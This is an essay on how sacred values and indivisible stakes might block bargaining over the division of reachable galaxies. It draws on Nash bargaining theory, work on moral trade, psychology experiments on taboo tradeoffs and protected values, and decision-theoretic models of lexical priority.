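# Sacred Values and Indivisible Stakes in Bargaining over the Cosmic Future

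## The problem of dividing the future among rival values

Many disputes over resources end with each party taking a part and giving up the rest. Sacred values and indivisible stakes can prevent this. A sacred value is one that its holders say nobody may compare with ordinary goods such as money, or exchange for them. An indivisible stake is something the parties cannot share in any way that leaves all of them better off than fighting. Both are familiar from quarrels over land and holy places, and could also matter in a future dispute over what a civilisation starting from Earth should do with the rest of the universe.

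Suppose two groups must agree on the use of distant galaxies. The settlers want to fill them with inhabited worlds, but would accept an even split. The preservers want the galaxies left as they are, and would not accept half, or even nine-tenths. Each group acts on a value system, a set of aims and principles that a person, a group or an artificial agent uses to rank possible futures. The settlers' offer looks generous, since half of the galaxies is far more than anyone has ever owned or protected. Whether it makes sense to improve the offer depends on why the preservers refuse.

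### Why the question arises

The question is speculative. It rests on the expectations that advanced AI could make it possible to settle space on a very large scale and that agreements made early in that process might last.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a paper about the absence of any sign of alien probes, puts the energy needed for a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light at roughly 10¹⁵ joules. A civilisation that commanded the power of a whole planet, about 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ watts, would produce that much in a tenth of a second or less. The paper argues that once AI runs the industry that builds the probes, filling a region of space with them takes almost no resources compared with everything else the civilisation does.

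The case for lasting agreements comes partly from *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. It describes a world where the main decision-makers are millions or even billions of times richer than people today and superintelligent systems make contracts that no party can break. It also warns of lock-in, where early decisions prevent later generations from reaching a much better future.

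Distance is another reason to expect early bargains to matter most. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The most distant delegates, sent as radio signals, would take 55 million years to arrive, and the congress's decisions would take as long to travel back. Nobody could easily check whether the inhabitants of a remote galaxy had kept the deal. Tomasik concludes that the future would be easiest to divide before the first self-copying probes leave, but doubts that minds which go on learning for billions of years would keep the goals their founders had bargained for. An early agreement could therefore be fragile, even if it is the best chance of a settlement.

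### How much there is to divide

Cosmic resources are the matter, energy and space that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use. On the standard picture of the universe, they are finite. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light leaving Earth today will never reach the most distant ones. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that the limit of what is reachable is now 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that limit, less than 5% of those now observable from Earth, and they contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

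Twenty billion galaxies is an upper bound. Ships with a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, though that is still some 20 million galaxies. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and Ord thinks it may be impossible to use. The count also assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, has constant strength. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025) casts some doubt on that assumption, and Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) reports that cosmologists disagree about the result.

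The expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies out of reach every year, which is an enormous loss in absolute terms but only one part in five billion of the total. Negotiators who talked for a thousand years would lose about 0.00002% of what they were dividing. The parties therefore have little physical reason to settle quickly. If they feel pressure, it will come from the fear that a rival will launch first.

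### When a deal beats a fight

Bargaining theory starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if there is no deal. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to the disagreement point.

Suppose that holding all the reachable galaxies is worth 1 to either side, and holding a fraction of them is worth that fraction. If the settlers and the preservers fight, each has an even chance of winning everything, and fighting reduces the value each side gets by 0.2 whether it wins or loses. Each side then expects 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from fighting. If they divide the galaxies, the settlers get a share x and the preservers get 1 − x. The settlers do better than fighting if x is above 0.3, and the preservers do better if 1 − x is above 0.3, which means that x must be below 0.7. Any division that gives the settlers between 0.3 and 0.7 is better for both sides than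 fighting.

The width of that range, 0.4, is the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting. A change in the odds moves the range without changing its width. If the settlers had an 80% chance of winning, they would expect 0.6 from a fight and the preservers would expect nothing, so the range would run from 0.6 to 1. Settlers who turned down half in that position would be holding out for a larger share, not objecting to sharing itself. A movement that is weak now but expects to grow can have the same motive, and Tomasik compares it to a young company deciding whether to sell. The comparison also shows the risk of holding out, since Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and by 2012 the stock market valued it at less.

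The range shows which deals are possible without settling which one the parties will choose. The best-known answer is the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal that makes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point as large as possible:

maximise (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the values of the deal to the two parties, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one. In the example the product is (x − 0.3) × (0.7 − x), which is largest at an even split. If fighting reduced the settlers' payoff by only 0.1 and the preservers' by 0.3, the range would run from 0.4 to 0.8 and the solution would give the settlers 0.6, because it favors the side that a breakdown would hurt less.

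*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) derives the rule from three conditions. No available deal may be better for both parties than the one they choose. Parties in exactly symmetrical positions must gain equally. Their choice must stay the same if some of the deals they passed over become unavailable. The derivation also assumes that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled, fully informed about each other's preferences, and able to compare accurately how much they want different things. Holders of sacred values reject such comparisons.

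The formula does not guarantee a result that is fair in a wider sense. Forethought notes that the outcome depends heavily on who holds power, what happens without an agreement (the disagreement point), and when the bargaining takes place, since people may want quite different things once they have become very rich. A party can also deliberately worsen the other side's disagreement point. In one of the essay's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can extract resources from Bob by credibly threatening to mistreat a great many animals.

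### Trade between moral views

So far, the only gain from agreement has been avoiding the losses of fighting. Parties who want different things can gain more than that by trading. In Nash's example, Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife in return for a book, a whip, a ball and a bat. The pen is worth 1 to Jack and 10 to Bill. Overall, Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5.

The same logic applies to moral disagreement. Tomasik describes two movements with equal chances of controlling the future: deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if that means eliminating most wild habitat. If total victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, each side expects 50 from a struggle, assuming the struggle itself causes no losses. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about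 the number of insects. A compromise could remove the animals that matter least to the ecologists and keep the rest, and Tomasik supposes that each side might value it at 60. The values total more than 100 because the sides rank the parts of nature differently.

A moral trade is an exchange that each side accepts because it makes the world better by that side's own values. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of two colleagues who are each about to donate $1,000, one to a campaign for gun rights and the other to a campaign for gun control. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so each would see a better result if both gave the money to Oxfam, which they both admire. Even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, both should still agree so long as each values a dollar to Oxfam more than a quarter as much as a dollar to their own campaign.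 Ord defines the term more broadly, as any trade that differences in moral views make possible, which also covers paying somebody to become a vegetarian. Under either definition, a party rejects any option that its own view ranks below no trade.

The gains from trade could be very large on the cosmic scale. Forethought imagines a majority with ordinary moral views and a minority of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority builds a good society of a familiar kind in the Milky Way, and the minority takes every other accessible galaxy. Each group gets nearly everything it wanted, because one galaxy is almost enough for the majority. Forethought expects much smaller gains if both sides hold linear values, on which twice the resources are always worth twice as much.

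### Three reasons for refusing a share

These examples don't explain why a group would reject every division, even one that gives it nine-tenths. The preservers could have any of three reasons for refusing, and each conflicts with a different part of the model.

Some parties may hold the untouched galaxies sacred. If so, territory is the wrong thing to offer them, however much is offered. The utility theory that Nash relied on assumes that for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as attractive. Someone who would not accept any risk of losing a sacred thing, whatever the material reward, violates that assumption, and ordinary numbers cannot represent their preferences. Agreement may still be possible if the offer is of a different kind. Tomasik notes that offers of money seem to make such people less willing to compromise, while offers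 that involve another sacred value can make them more willing.

Part of the stake may instead be worthless to them. If they want a universe without settlement anywhere, a single settled galaxy spoils it, so controlling half the galaxies is worth nothing to them. They need not regard the matter as sacred, and might give up the whole claim for something else they wanted. Milder forms of the problem can also prevent a division. Tomasik considers an agent that builds one gigantic happy brain and values it by the square of the matter in it, so that half the matter is worth only a quarter as much. Under the assumptions used above, such an agent still expects 0.3 from a fight, and needs about 55% of the galaxies to do as well from a deal. A rival with linear values could give it that much and still do better than by fighting. Two agents of this kind could not both have 55%, so no division would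 satisfy them, though both would prefer a coin toss for the whole to a war over it. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

The preservers may instead be willing to share but pretend otherwise to get a larger share. If they can convince the settlers that they will walk away from anything less than 0.69, the settlers must choose between 0.31 from the deal and 0.3 from a fight, so they do better by giving in. The preservers then get 0.69 instead of the 0.5 they would get from an even split. To be convincing, they may need a commitment, which is a step that binds a party to a future course or penalizes it for changing course. If both sides demand 0.69, the demands add up to 1.38, which is more than the whole, so the talks fail and each side is left with the 0.3 it expects from fighting.

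These reasons rest on different kinds of evidence. Psychologists can study sacred values in people alive today, but an artificial agent need not share the psychology they find. The arithmetic of worthless parts and of hard bargaining holds for any agent with the relevant preferences, but it doesn't show how many agents will have them. Nash's bargainers know each other's preferences completely, so they would know the reason for any refusal. The settlers would have to infer it from what the preservers say and do, and preservers who are bluffing have an incentive to seem sincere.

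## What it means to hold a value sacred

In the example of the settlers and the preservers, a side that refuses to trade could be objecting to the terms on offer, to taking part in any harm, or to weighing the galaxies against other goods at all. Psychologists who study sacred values have described each of these objections.

### Definitions from psychology

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as any value that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendent importance, so that its members must not compare it with ordinary values, trade it for them or otherwise mix the two. The value need not be religious. The paper's examples include faith in God, but also racial equality for social democrats and individual autonomy for radical libertarians. The definition concerns what a community declares, so a value can count as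 sacred even if its holders sometimes give part of it up.

On this account, even comparing a sacred value with money does damage, or as Tetlock and colleagues put it, "to compare is to destroy". Parents who work out how much money would make up for the loss of a child have already failed as parents, even if they then refuse every offer.

Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, had already tried to explain which comparisons offend people. They start from Fiske's theory that people deal with one another in four basic ways, and that different comparisons make sense in each.

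| Kind of relation | What people can compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Only who belongs and who does not | Every citizen may enjoy the national parks |
| Authority ranking | Which of two comes first | Federal law takes precedence over state law |
| Equality matching | Differences that people can add and subtract | Members of a car pool take turns at driving |
| Market pricing | Ratios, which allow a price for any mixture of goods | Wages, rents and interest rates |

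A tradeoff becomes taboo when somebody applies the rules of one kind of relationship to something that people handle under another. Fiske and Tetlock imagine a woman who wants to join a car pool as its fifth member. She proposes to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth because her car, a Mercedes, is more comfortable. Car buyers weigh comfort against cost all the time, but in a car pool the proposal seems selfish and odd. People usually object most when somebody puts a price on something they share communally. The 2000 paper uses the term "taboo tradeoff" more narrowly, to mean exchanging something sacred for an ordinary good such as money.

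The boundaries differ between cultures and move over time. Between the Civil War and the First World War, Americans stopped accepting that a man could pay somebody else to do his military service. Nobody has settled which kind of relation covers distant galaxies. Fiske and Tetlock expect people in new situations to argue from familiar ones, so one person might think of a galaxy as a national park and another as a plot of land.

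*Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) defines protected values as those that resist tradeoffs with other values, particularly economic ones. Baron and Spranca think that these values come from rules about actions, and that people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. They predict that people who hold such values will pay little attention to the amount of harm, feel more responsible for their own involvement than for other people's, see the rule as a moral obligation, become angry at proposed tradeoffs, and persuade themselves that no tradeoff is necessary.

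Researchers usually identify a protected value with a single question. Lim and Baron asked students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States about 20 actions, such as logging untouched forests and exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. For each action, students could say that they did not oppose it, that it was acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or that nobody should allow it under any circumstances. They chose the absolute answer 54.5% of the time, though Lim and Baron had picked actions likely to provoke it.

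These accounts suggest different ways to approach the preservers. If Fiske and Tetlock are right, the settlers might do better to offer terms that suit the relation, such as joint guardianship instead of payment. If the preservers follow a rule about their own actions, they might tolerate an arrangement in which others do the harm. If comparison itself is the offence, even opening talks could offend them. Some of the definitions also extend more easily beyond human beings, since an artificial agent could follow an absolute rule against certain exchanges without belonging to a moral community.

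### Preferences, rules and comparisons that people cannot make

A person with a strong preference for keeping a house may turn down ten offers and accept the eleventh. In economic terms, money can replace the house at a finite rate, whereas someone who holds a protected value claims that the rate is infinite. Unlike most people attached to a house, holders of protected values also make a claim about everyone else. In Lim and Baron's survey, 87% of the answers that opposed an action absolutely also said it would be wrong even in a country where everybody thought it was fine, compared with 62% of the answers that opposed it less than absolutely.

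Moral rules about one's own acts overlap with sacred values but are not the same. *On Defending Deontology* (1998) describes constraints, which forbid certain kinds of action even when breaking them would make the world somewhat better. A constraint need not be absolute. For example, a rule against lying might give way in a terrible emergency. A sacred value can also require people to act. In Lim and Baron's survey, 83% of the absolute answers came with the view that people are obligated to try to stop the action.

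Experiments disagree about whether protected values more strongly forbid people to cause harm or oblige them to prevent it. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected Values and Omission Bias*, found that people with protected values were especially reluctant to cause harm by acting, compared with letting it happen. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that in environmental scenarios, protected values went more often with a duty to act than with a prohibition on acting. The difference would matter to the settlers because preservers with a duty to protect might try to stop them, while preservers with only a prohibition would just refuse to settle any galaxy themselves.

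Some refusals to compare have nothing to do with sacredness. Fiske and Tetlock suggest that armies would find it hard to agree how many lieutenants to exchange for two generals, because rank orders officers but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Negotiators in that position do not know what a fair exchange would be, and more experience could help them. People who will not put a price on a friendship know to refuse money for it. They believe that the comparison would damage the friendship, and better information about prices would not change their minds.

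### Four ways to write the refusal down

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, has at least four ways to represent a sacred value. They differ most clearly over small risks. Suppose the preservers hold one untouched galaxy sacred. The settlers want permission for a nearby project that has a 1 in 100 million chance of wrecking it, and they offer an enormous ordinary benefit in return.

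The simplest way to represent a sacred value is to give the loss of the galaxy a utility of minus infinity. Expected utility theory multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Any chance of losing the galaxy therefore gives an option an expected utility of minus infinity, which no finite benefit can offset, so the preservers refuse. But if the galaxy already faces even a slight danger from something else, refusing also has an expected utility of minus infinity, and the preservers have no reason to prefer either option.

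*How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) illustrates the problem with a doctor who must choose between three drugs for a fatal disease. All three would cure it, but their probabilities of killing the patient are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If a death has infinite negative value, the three drugs are equally good choices.

Lexical priority avoids this result. It gives every outcome two scores, one for the sacred value and one for everything else, and any gain in the sacred score outranks every gain in the ordinary one. The agent uses the ordinary score only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. If losing the galaxy scores (−1, 0) and the settlers' benefit is worth G, their project scores (−0.00000001, G). Refusing it scores (0, 0), so the preservers refuse however large G is. Lexical priority also requires the doctor to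 use the safest drug.

A constraint on conduct forbids the preservers to destroy the galaxy, but it does not by itself settle whether they may risk destroying it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers the possible rules for such risks. A rule against taking any risk at all would make the preservers refuse a project that might destroy the galaxy, but it would also forbid almost everything else, because nearly every action has some chance of violating the constraint. A rule against only those actions that are certain to destroy the galaxy would let them accept the project, but it would hardly ever apply, because almost nothing is certain. A rule with a cutoff would let them accept any project whose risk is low enough. Oddly, though, if the cutoff is 1%, the preservers may approve either of two projects that each carry an independent risk of 0.9%, but not both,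 because their combined risk is about 1.8%.

The last possibility is that the preservers have a price, but it is so high that nobody has ever offered it. Suppose they would give up the galaxy for benefits worth a trillion dollars. A 1 in 100 million chance of losing it then costs them $10,000 (10¹² × 10⁻⁸), so they should accept the settlers' offer if it is worth more than that. In talks about handing over the whole galaxy, nobody could tell them apart from people with no price until somebody offered a trillion dollars.

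In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested whether people who hold a value sacred will accept a small risk to it. They asked 49 people to imagine that they were US officials deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms included deaths from allergic reactions and the extinction of a wild plant. Some participants said they would accept the wheat only if it caused no harm, or not at all. In 43% of the cases where participants said this, they still approved the wheat when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million. When the chance of harm was 1 in 10, they approved it in only 7.5% of those cases.

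Infinite weight and strict lexical priority cannot explain those approvals. A large but finite weight can, and so can a cutoff below which people treat chances as zero, which Baron and Leshner acknowledge may happen. The participants' values still made a large difference. When they had not declared the harm unacceptable, they approved the wheat in about 86% of cases at the lowest risk.

### Lexical priority and the continuity axiom

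Even if few people follow strict lexical priority, somebody could design an artificial agent that does. Such an agent would violate the continuity axiom, an assumption about gambles that Nash's utility theory relies on. Under this axiom, if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some probability p makes Y exactly as attractive as a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

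Let X be a safe galaxy plus a benefit worth 100, let Y be a safe galaxy with no benefit, and let Z be a wrecked galaxy. Their scores are:

X = (0, 100)  Y = (0, 0)  Z = (−1, 0)

The gamble then scores (−(1 − p), 100p). If p is 1, the gamble is simply X, which the agent prefers to Y. If p is even slightly below 1, the first score is negative, so the agent prefers Y. No value of p makes the agent indifferent between the gamble and Y.

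An agent can break the axiom and still be consistent. Smith notes that an ordered list of numbers can still represent the agent's preferences if they satisfy the other standard axioms. Nash's bargaining solution requires a single number for each party's gain, so it does not directly apply to such an agent.

The practical problem is that exact ties are rare. Almost any two plans differ slightly in the risk they pose to the sacred thing, perhaps by one part in a thousand trillion, and that difference settles the choice whatever else is at stake. Huemer gives the example of a donor who believes great art outranks any quantity of lesser benefits. Almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece with enough training, so by that belief the donor should give everything to art schools and nothing to the poor.

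Lexical preservers would spend everything they had on guarding their galaxy for as long as more spending made it any safer. This would make them surprisingly easy to bargain with in one respect. Although they would reject any offer that slightly increased the risk to their galaxy, they would give up every ordinary good they owned to reduce that risk slightly. Settlers who could offer such a reduction might obtain almost anything from them except the galaxy.

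Some philosophers try to keep lexical priority while limiting how much tiny risks affect decisions. *Moral Priorities under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) argues that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Smith develops Lee-Stronach's proposal that agents may ignore risks below some threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 50 million, someone could drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend despite a 1 in 100 million chance of killing a person on the way.

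Repeated risks are a problem for any such threshold. If the preservers approved a separate project beside each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, each with a 1 in 100 million risk of losing that galaxy, they should expect to lose about 200 of them. The result can also depend on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Smith describes a huge pile of identical painkillers, one of which is poisoned. If the agent treats each pill as a separate outcome, all the outcomes may fall below the threshold, including the harmless ones, leaving the agent with none to consider. Smith proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, not by its probability alone.

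### Insensitivity to quantity

People who hold a value sacred often say that harming one holy place would be as wrong as harming ten. In *Attending to Moral Values*, Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues give the similar example of an environmentalist who thinks clearing one acre of ancient forest is no less wrong than clearing five. Psychologists call this insensitivity to quantity. It makes sense if the person is asking whether anyone has broken a rule, because clearing the first acre already breaks it. Under linear values, by contrast, clearing five acres is five times as bad as clearing one.

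Strong feelings do not seem to explain the pattern. Lim and Baron asked students whether an action was worse if twice as many people did it. Students who opposed the action absolutely answered yes 36% of the time, compared with 50% for students who opposed it less than absolutely. The pattern is not limited to sacred values, either. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments on similar effects in how much people will pay for public goods.

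The wording of the question can even reverse the result. Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave 74 students several dilemmas, including one about a dam that threatened 20 species of fish. Opening the dam would save them but wipe out some species downstream. Half of the students were asked for the largest number of species they would accept losing downstream to save the 20. Those with protected values gave smaller numbers than the others, as if causing an extinction mattered more to them than the total number of species lost.

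The remaining students answered yes or no to a series of losses of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species. In this group, those with protected values accepted larger losses than the others to save the 20. Bartels and Medin suggest that the open question draws attention to whether one should cause harm at all, while the series draws attention to the balance of harms. Baron has objected that answers at either extreme may reflect a simple preference for acting or not acting, without any counting.

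Baron and Leshner also found that amounts matter when people see them side by side. In another experiment, participants judged risks of 1, 5, 25 or 125 instances of a harm, such as the extinction of a species. Approval fell as the number rose, by about as much for protected values as for others. People's general statements about quantity are therefore a poor guide to how they will judge a set of concrete proposals. If the settlers asked how many galaxies they could take, they might get a flat refusal even from people who would find some detailed plans more acceptable than others.

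An artificial agent could combine these features in ways that are uncommon among people. Infinite weight makes ten losses no worse than one, but an agent with lexical priority can count every loss. Ten wrecked galaxies would score (−10, 0) and one would score (−1, 0), so the agent would wreck one sacred galaxy to save ten others. An agent with an absolute constraint against wrecking galaxies would refuse. Neither would trade a galaxy for ordinary goods, but they would respond differently if the settlers offered to spare more galaxies. An offer to leave nine-tenths of the galaxies untouched is much better than an offer to leave half for preservers who count each loss, but no better for those who think settling one galaxy is as wrong as settling many.

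## Taboo tradeoffs and how firmly people refuse them

People who hold a value sacred still accept some exchanges that involve it, depending largely on what they would get in return and how the exchange is described to them.

### Routine, taboo and tragic tradeoffs

Suppose a hospital director has $1,000,000 to spend. Choosing between better equipment and higher salaries for doctors is a routine tradeoff, because both are ordinary goods. But the same money could pay for a liver transplant for Johnny, a desperately ill five-year-old. Weighing his life against equipment and salaries is a taboo tradeoff, because it sets a sacred value against ordinary goods. If the director must give the only available liver to either Johnny or an equally sick six-year-old, the tradeoff is tragic, because both lives are sacred.

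Tetlock and colleagues invented this director for an experiment in their 2000 paper. They expected people to react to taboo tradeoffs with moral outrage, which includes anger, harsh judgments of a person's character and a wish to punish. They also expected moral cleansing, in which people act to reaffirm the value under threat. If comparison itself threatens the value, merely considering the exchange should cause both reactions.

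### The penalty for thinking it over

The paper's first experiment compared taboo tradeoffs with routine ones. Between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political organisations, 90 of whom they could clearly classify as libertarians, conservatives, liberals or Marxist socialists. The students judged five routine purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, such as votes, human organs and adoption rights for orphans. On a scale from 1 to 7, their outrage averaged 4.48 for taboo purchases and 2.68 for routine ones. Neither kind annoyed the 12 libertarians much, while the 14 socialists disliked even the routine purchases more than the other groups did. Students in the same country at the same time thus differed a good deal in what they considered taboo.

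In the second experiment, each of 228 participants read one of eight versions of the director's story. The director weighed Johnny's life against either the money or the other boy's life. He either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it after long thought. Participants then rated him and his decision.

| What the director weighs | What he chooses | Average outrage if he decides quickly (1 to 7) | Average outrage if he decides slowly (1 to 7) |
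|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life against $1,000,000 | Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny's life against $1,000,000 | The hospital's other needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny's life against another boy's | Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Johnny's life against another boy's | The other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Johnny gets his transplant in both versions of the top row, but participants were much angrier at the director who hesitated, and more willing to see him lose his job or to end a friendship with him. When a director had to choose between two children, participants judged him more favorably if he thought for a long time. The slow director also found the decision harder, so participants may have objected more to his being tempted by the money than to the time he took.

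The result suggests that people with sacred values may trust their negotiators less for considering an offer, even if the negotiators then refuse it. The preservers' representatives, for example, might lose their supporters' trust by asking for a month to study the settlers' offer. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post about a book chapter by Tetlock, describes a study of how students judged politicians who gave different kinds of argument about abortion. The more fully politicians acknowledged that the issue involved a difficult tradeoff, the less their own side trusted and respected them. They gained little approval from the other side, and only deeply ambivalent students liked them better for it. Leaders who are privately unsure therefore have a reason to refuse quickly in public, so a quick public refusal is weak evidence of what they would accept.

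This social penalty depends on an audience, so an artificial agent could examine a million offers in private without incurring it, unless the people it represented could inspect its reasoning and objected to what they found.

### The wish to cleanse

To measure moral cleansing, Tetlock and colleagues asked the students in the first experiment how willing they were to campaign against a fictitious ballot proposal to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before reading the list of purchases, and half afterwards. Liberals averaged 4.35 out of 7 beforehand and 5.68 afterwards, and conservatives averaged 4.48 and 5.46. The order made almost no difference among libertarians, who approved of the sales, or socialists, who wanted to stop them in either case.

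In the hospital experiment, participants rated their willingness to help an organ donation campaign at an average of 5.33 when the director had thought for a long time about Johnny and the money, and 4.46 when he had decided quickly.

The evidence for cleansing is weaker than the evidence for outrage. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may not have felt contaminated. A story about an expensive liver might simply have persuaded them that hospitals needed more donors. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and the effects were modest, with the experimental conditions explaining 7% of the variation in cleansing in the hospital study.

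### Upsetting but easy

People judging the director may react differently from people who have to make the choice themselves. *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* (Hanselmann and Tanner, 2008) put participants in the position of the decision maker. In the first experiment, 84 students at the University of Zurich each considered a routine, a taboo and a tragic choice. The routine choice was between job offers. In one taboo scenario, the student was president of a village authority after a severe flood and had to choose between better flood protection and a facelift for the village square.

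Students rated the taboo choices as slightly more upsetting than the routine ones, at 3.28 against 2.90 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they found the taboo choices easier, with an average difficulty of 2.34 compared with 2.89. Tragic choices were the most upsetting and the most difficult, scoring 4.75 for negative emotions and 5.25 for difficulty. A second experiment with 130 students measured difficulty and emotion more thoroughly, and the two again diverged.

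A likely explanation is that a sacred value removes the need to weigh anything. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* points out that people who don't drink never have to wonder whether they have had enough. But the scenarios may exaggerate how easy it is to refuse a tradeoff. A prettier village square is a weak temptation, and many people with no sacred values would also choose the flood protection. Hanselmann and Tanner's findings show that people can easily dismiss a modest ordinary benefit, but they don't show how people would feel about an enormous one.

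If the pattern holds in negotiations, a quick, irritated refusal would suggest that the preservers see only ordinary goods in the settlers' offer. If they visibly struggle to refuse, that would suggest the offer includes something else they hold sacred.

### When absolute values give way

Baron and Leshner found that participants often accepted very small risks to values they had called absolute. They also tried to change people's minds by argument. They first asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old forest or buying clothes made by children. In 57% of their answers, the students said that no benefit could ever justify the action. They could think of an exception in about half of those cases but withdrew the absolute answer in only about 10% of them, which suggests that many people can imagine an exception to a rule and still call it absolute.

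Some people might give absolute answers because the questionnaire offers too few options. In a second study, Baron and Leshner let people say that an action was wrong as a general rule but had exceptions, or that the benefits could in theory be great enough to justify it but never were in practice. Even so, in 38% of the answers, people said they could not imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable.

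A later experiment had a better control, because participants looked for exceptions to only some of their values. Absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% for those values and barely changed for the rest. Most of the exceptions involved more of the same good, such as sacrificing one species to save several others, so those exceptions don't show that participants would sell a species for money. Earlier questions in the experiment may also have suggested exceptions of this kind.

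Baron and Leshner also asked people to imagine being the US president and having to cut one of two programs that they had said should be protected. In 66% of these cases, participants thought it would not be immoral to cut either one. They were more likely to say that such conflicts could always be avoided when the programs were protected (23%) than when they were not (12%). Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". That description fits the participants who changed their answers, but in the experiments on exceptions, most absolute answers did not change when challenged.

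The negotiation researchers Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni call a value "pseudo-sacred" when people describe it as beyond trade but will trade it under certain conditions. These people may be bluffing, or they may be sincere but not yet have thought about a case in which refusing would be terrible. Bluffers may give way when the other side calls their bluff or offers enough. Sincere people may need time to consider the exceptions, preferably in private, because their supporters may judge them harshly for hesitating.

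### Describing the trade differently

According to Tetlock's *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003), people often go along with a taboo tradeoff once somebody redescribes it as routine or tragic. For example, the hospital director could say that the $1,000,000 would buy equipment that saves several other children. He would then be choosing between lives, and his long hesitation would look like a sign of respect.

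*Sacred vs. Pseudo-Sacred Values* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) gives two examples from earlier research on how people react to such descriptions. In one, President Clinton was accused of selling access to the Lincoln Bedroom in the White House, supposedly for about $250,000. His defense that friends do favors for friends reduced people's outrage, especially among Democrats. In the other, a rich student wanted a poorer housemate to do his chores. Observers thought less badly of him if he paid the housemate's share of the electricity bill than if he paid the housemate directly.

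The housemate is doing chores for money in either case. Other attempts to overcome a taboo change the deal itself. *Tetlock and Taboo* describes a study in which 90% of respondents opposed markets in organs and adoption rights. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers for organs and babies, that everyone had a high guaranteed income, and that every other way of meeting the need had failed. Opposition fell to 60%. Respondents had objected to exploitation and unfairness to the poor, so those still opposed either had other reasons too or doubted that the safeguards would work.

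In future bargaining, settlers might reassure some people by calling their payment for a galaxy a "gift between friends." An agent that ranked outcomes consistently would ignore the label and respond only to a change in the terms.

Political rivals can also undo a favorable description of a tradeoff. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic expect politicians to defend their own tradeoffs as tragic while accusing their opponents of putting a price on children's lives or national honor. If the settlers said that filling a galaxy would allow trillions of people to live, hardliners among the preservers could reply that the settlers were only making their greed sound better.

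### Whether refusal weakens as the stakes rise

The tradeoffs in these studies were hypothetical. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic note that, apart from some work on religion, martyrdom and suicide terrorism, psychologists have measured what people profess, not what they do. Participants lose nothing by condemning the hospital director, so the studies may exaggerate how firmly people would refuse a real tradeoff. The studies may also understate it, because participants who admit an exception on a questionnaire lose nothing either, and they might refuse if a real forest were about to be logged.

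Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic argue that refusal must weaken as the stakes rise, because nobody can spend unlimited amounts on every sacred cause. A hospital that paid any price to save each patient would soon run out of money for others. They think most people are "semi-hypocrites" who care about their principles but accept, at some level, that even the most precious things can become too expensive to defend. They predict that if a rival power started editing embryos to produce smarter and stronger citizens, Americans who now oppose such enhancement would eventually find a way to accept it.

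The argument is plausible, but it is inferred from scarcity rather than tested by experiment. It shows that a society has to set priorities, but its members may still not openly agree to a price, because officials can set one quietly while everybody continues to call life priceless. The argument also applies less well to a party that loses little by refusing. If the preservers were already rich and wanted few ordinary goods, losing whatever the settlers had offered might not matter much to them.

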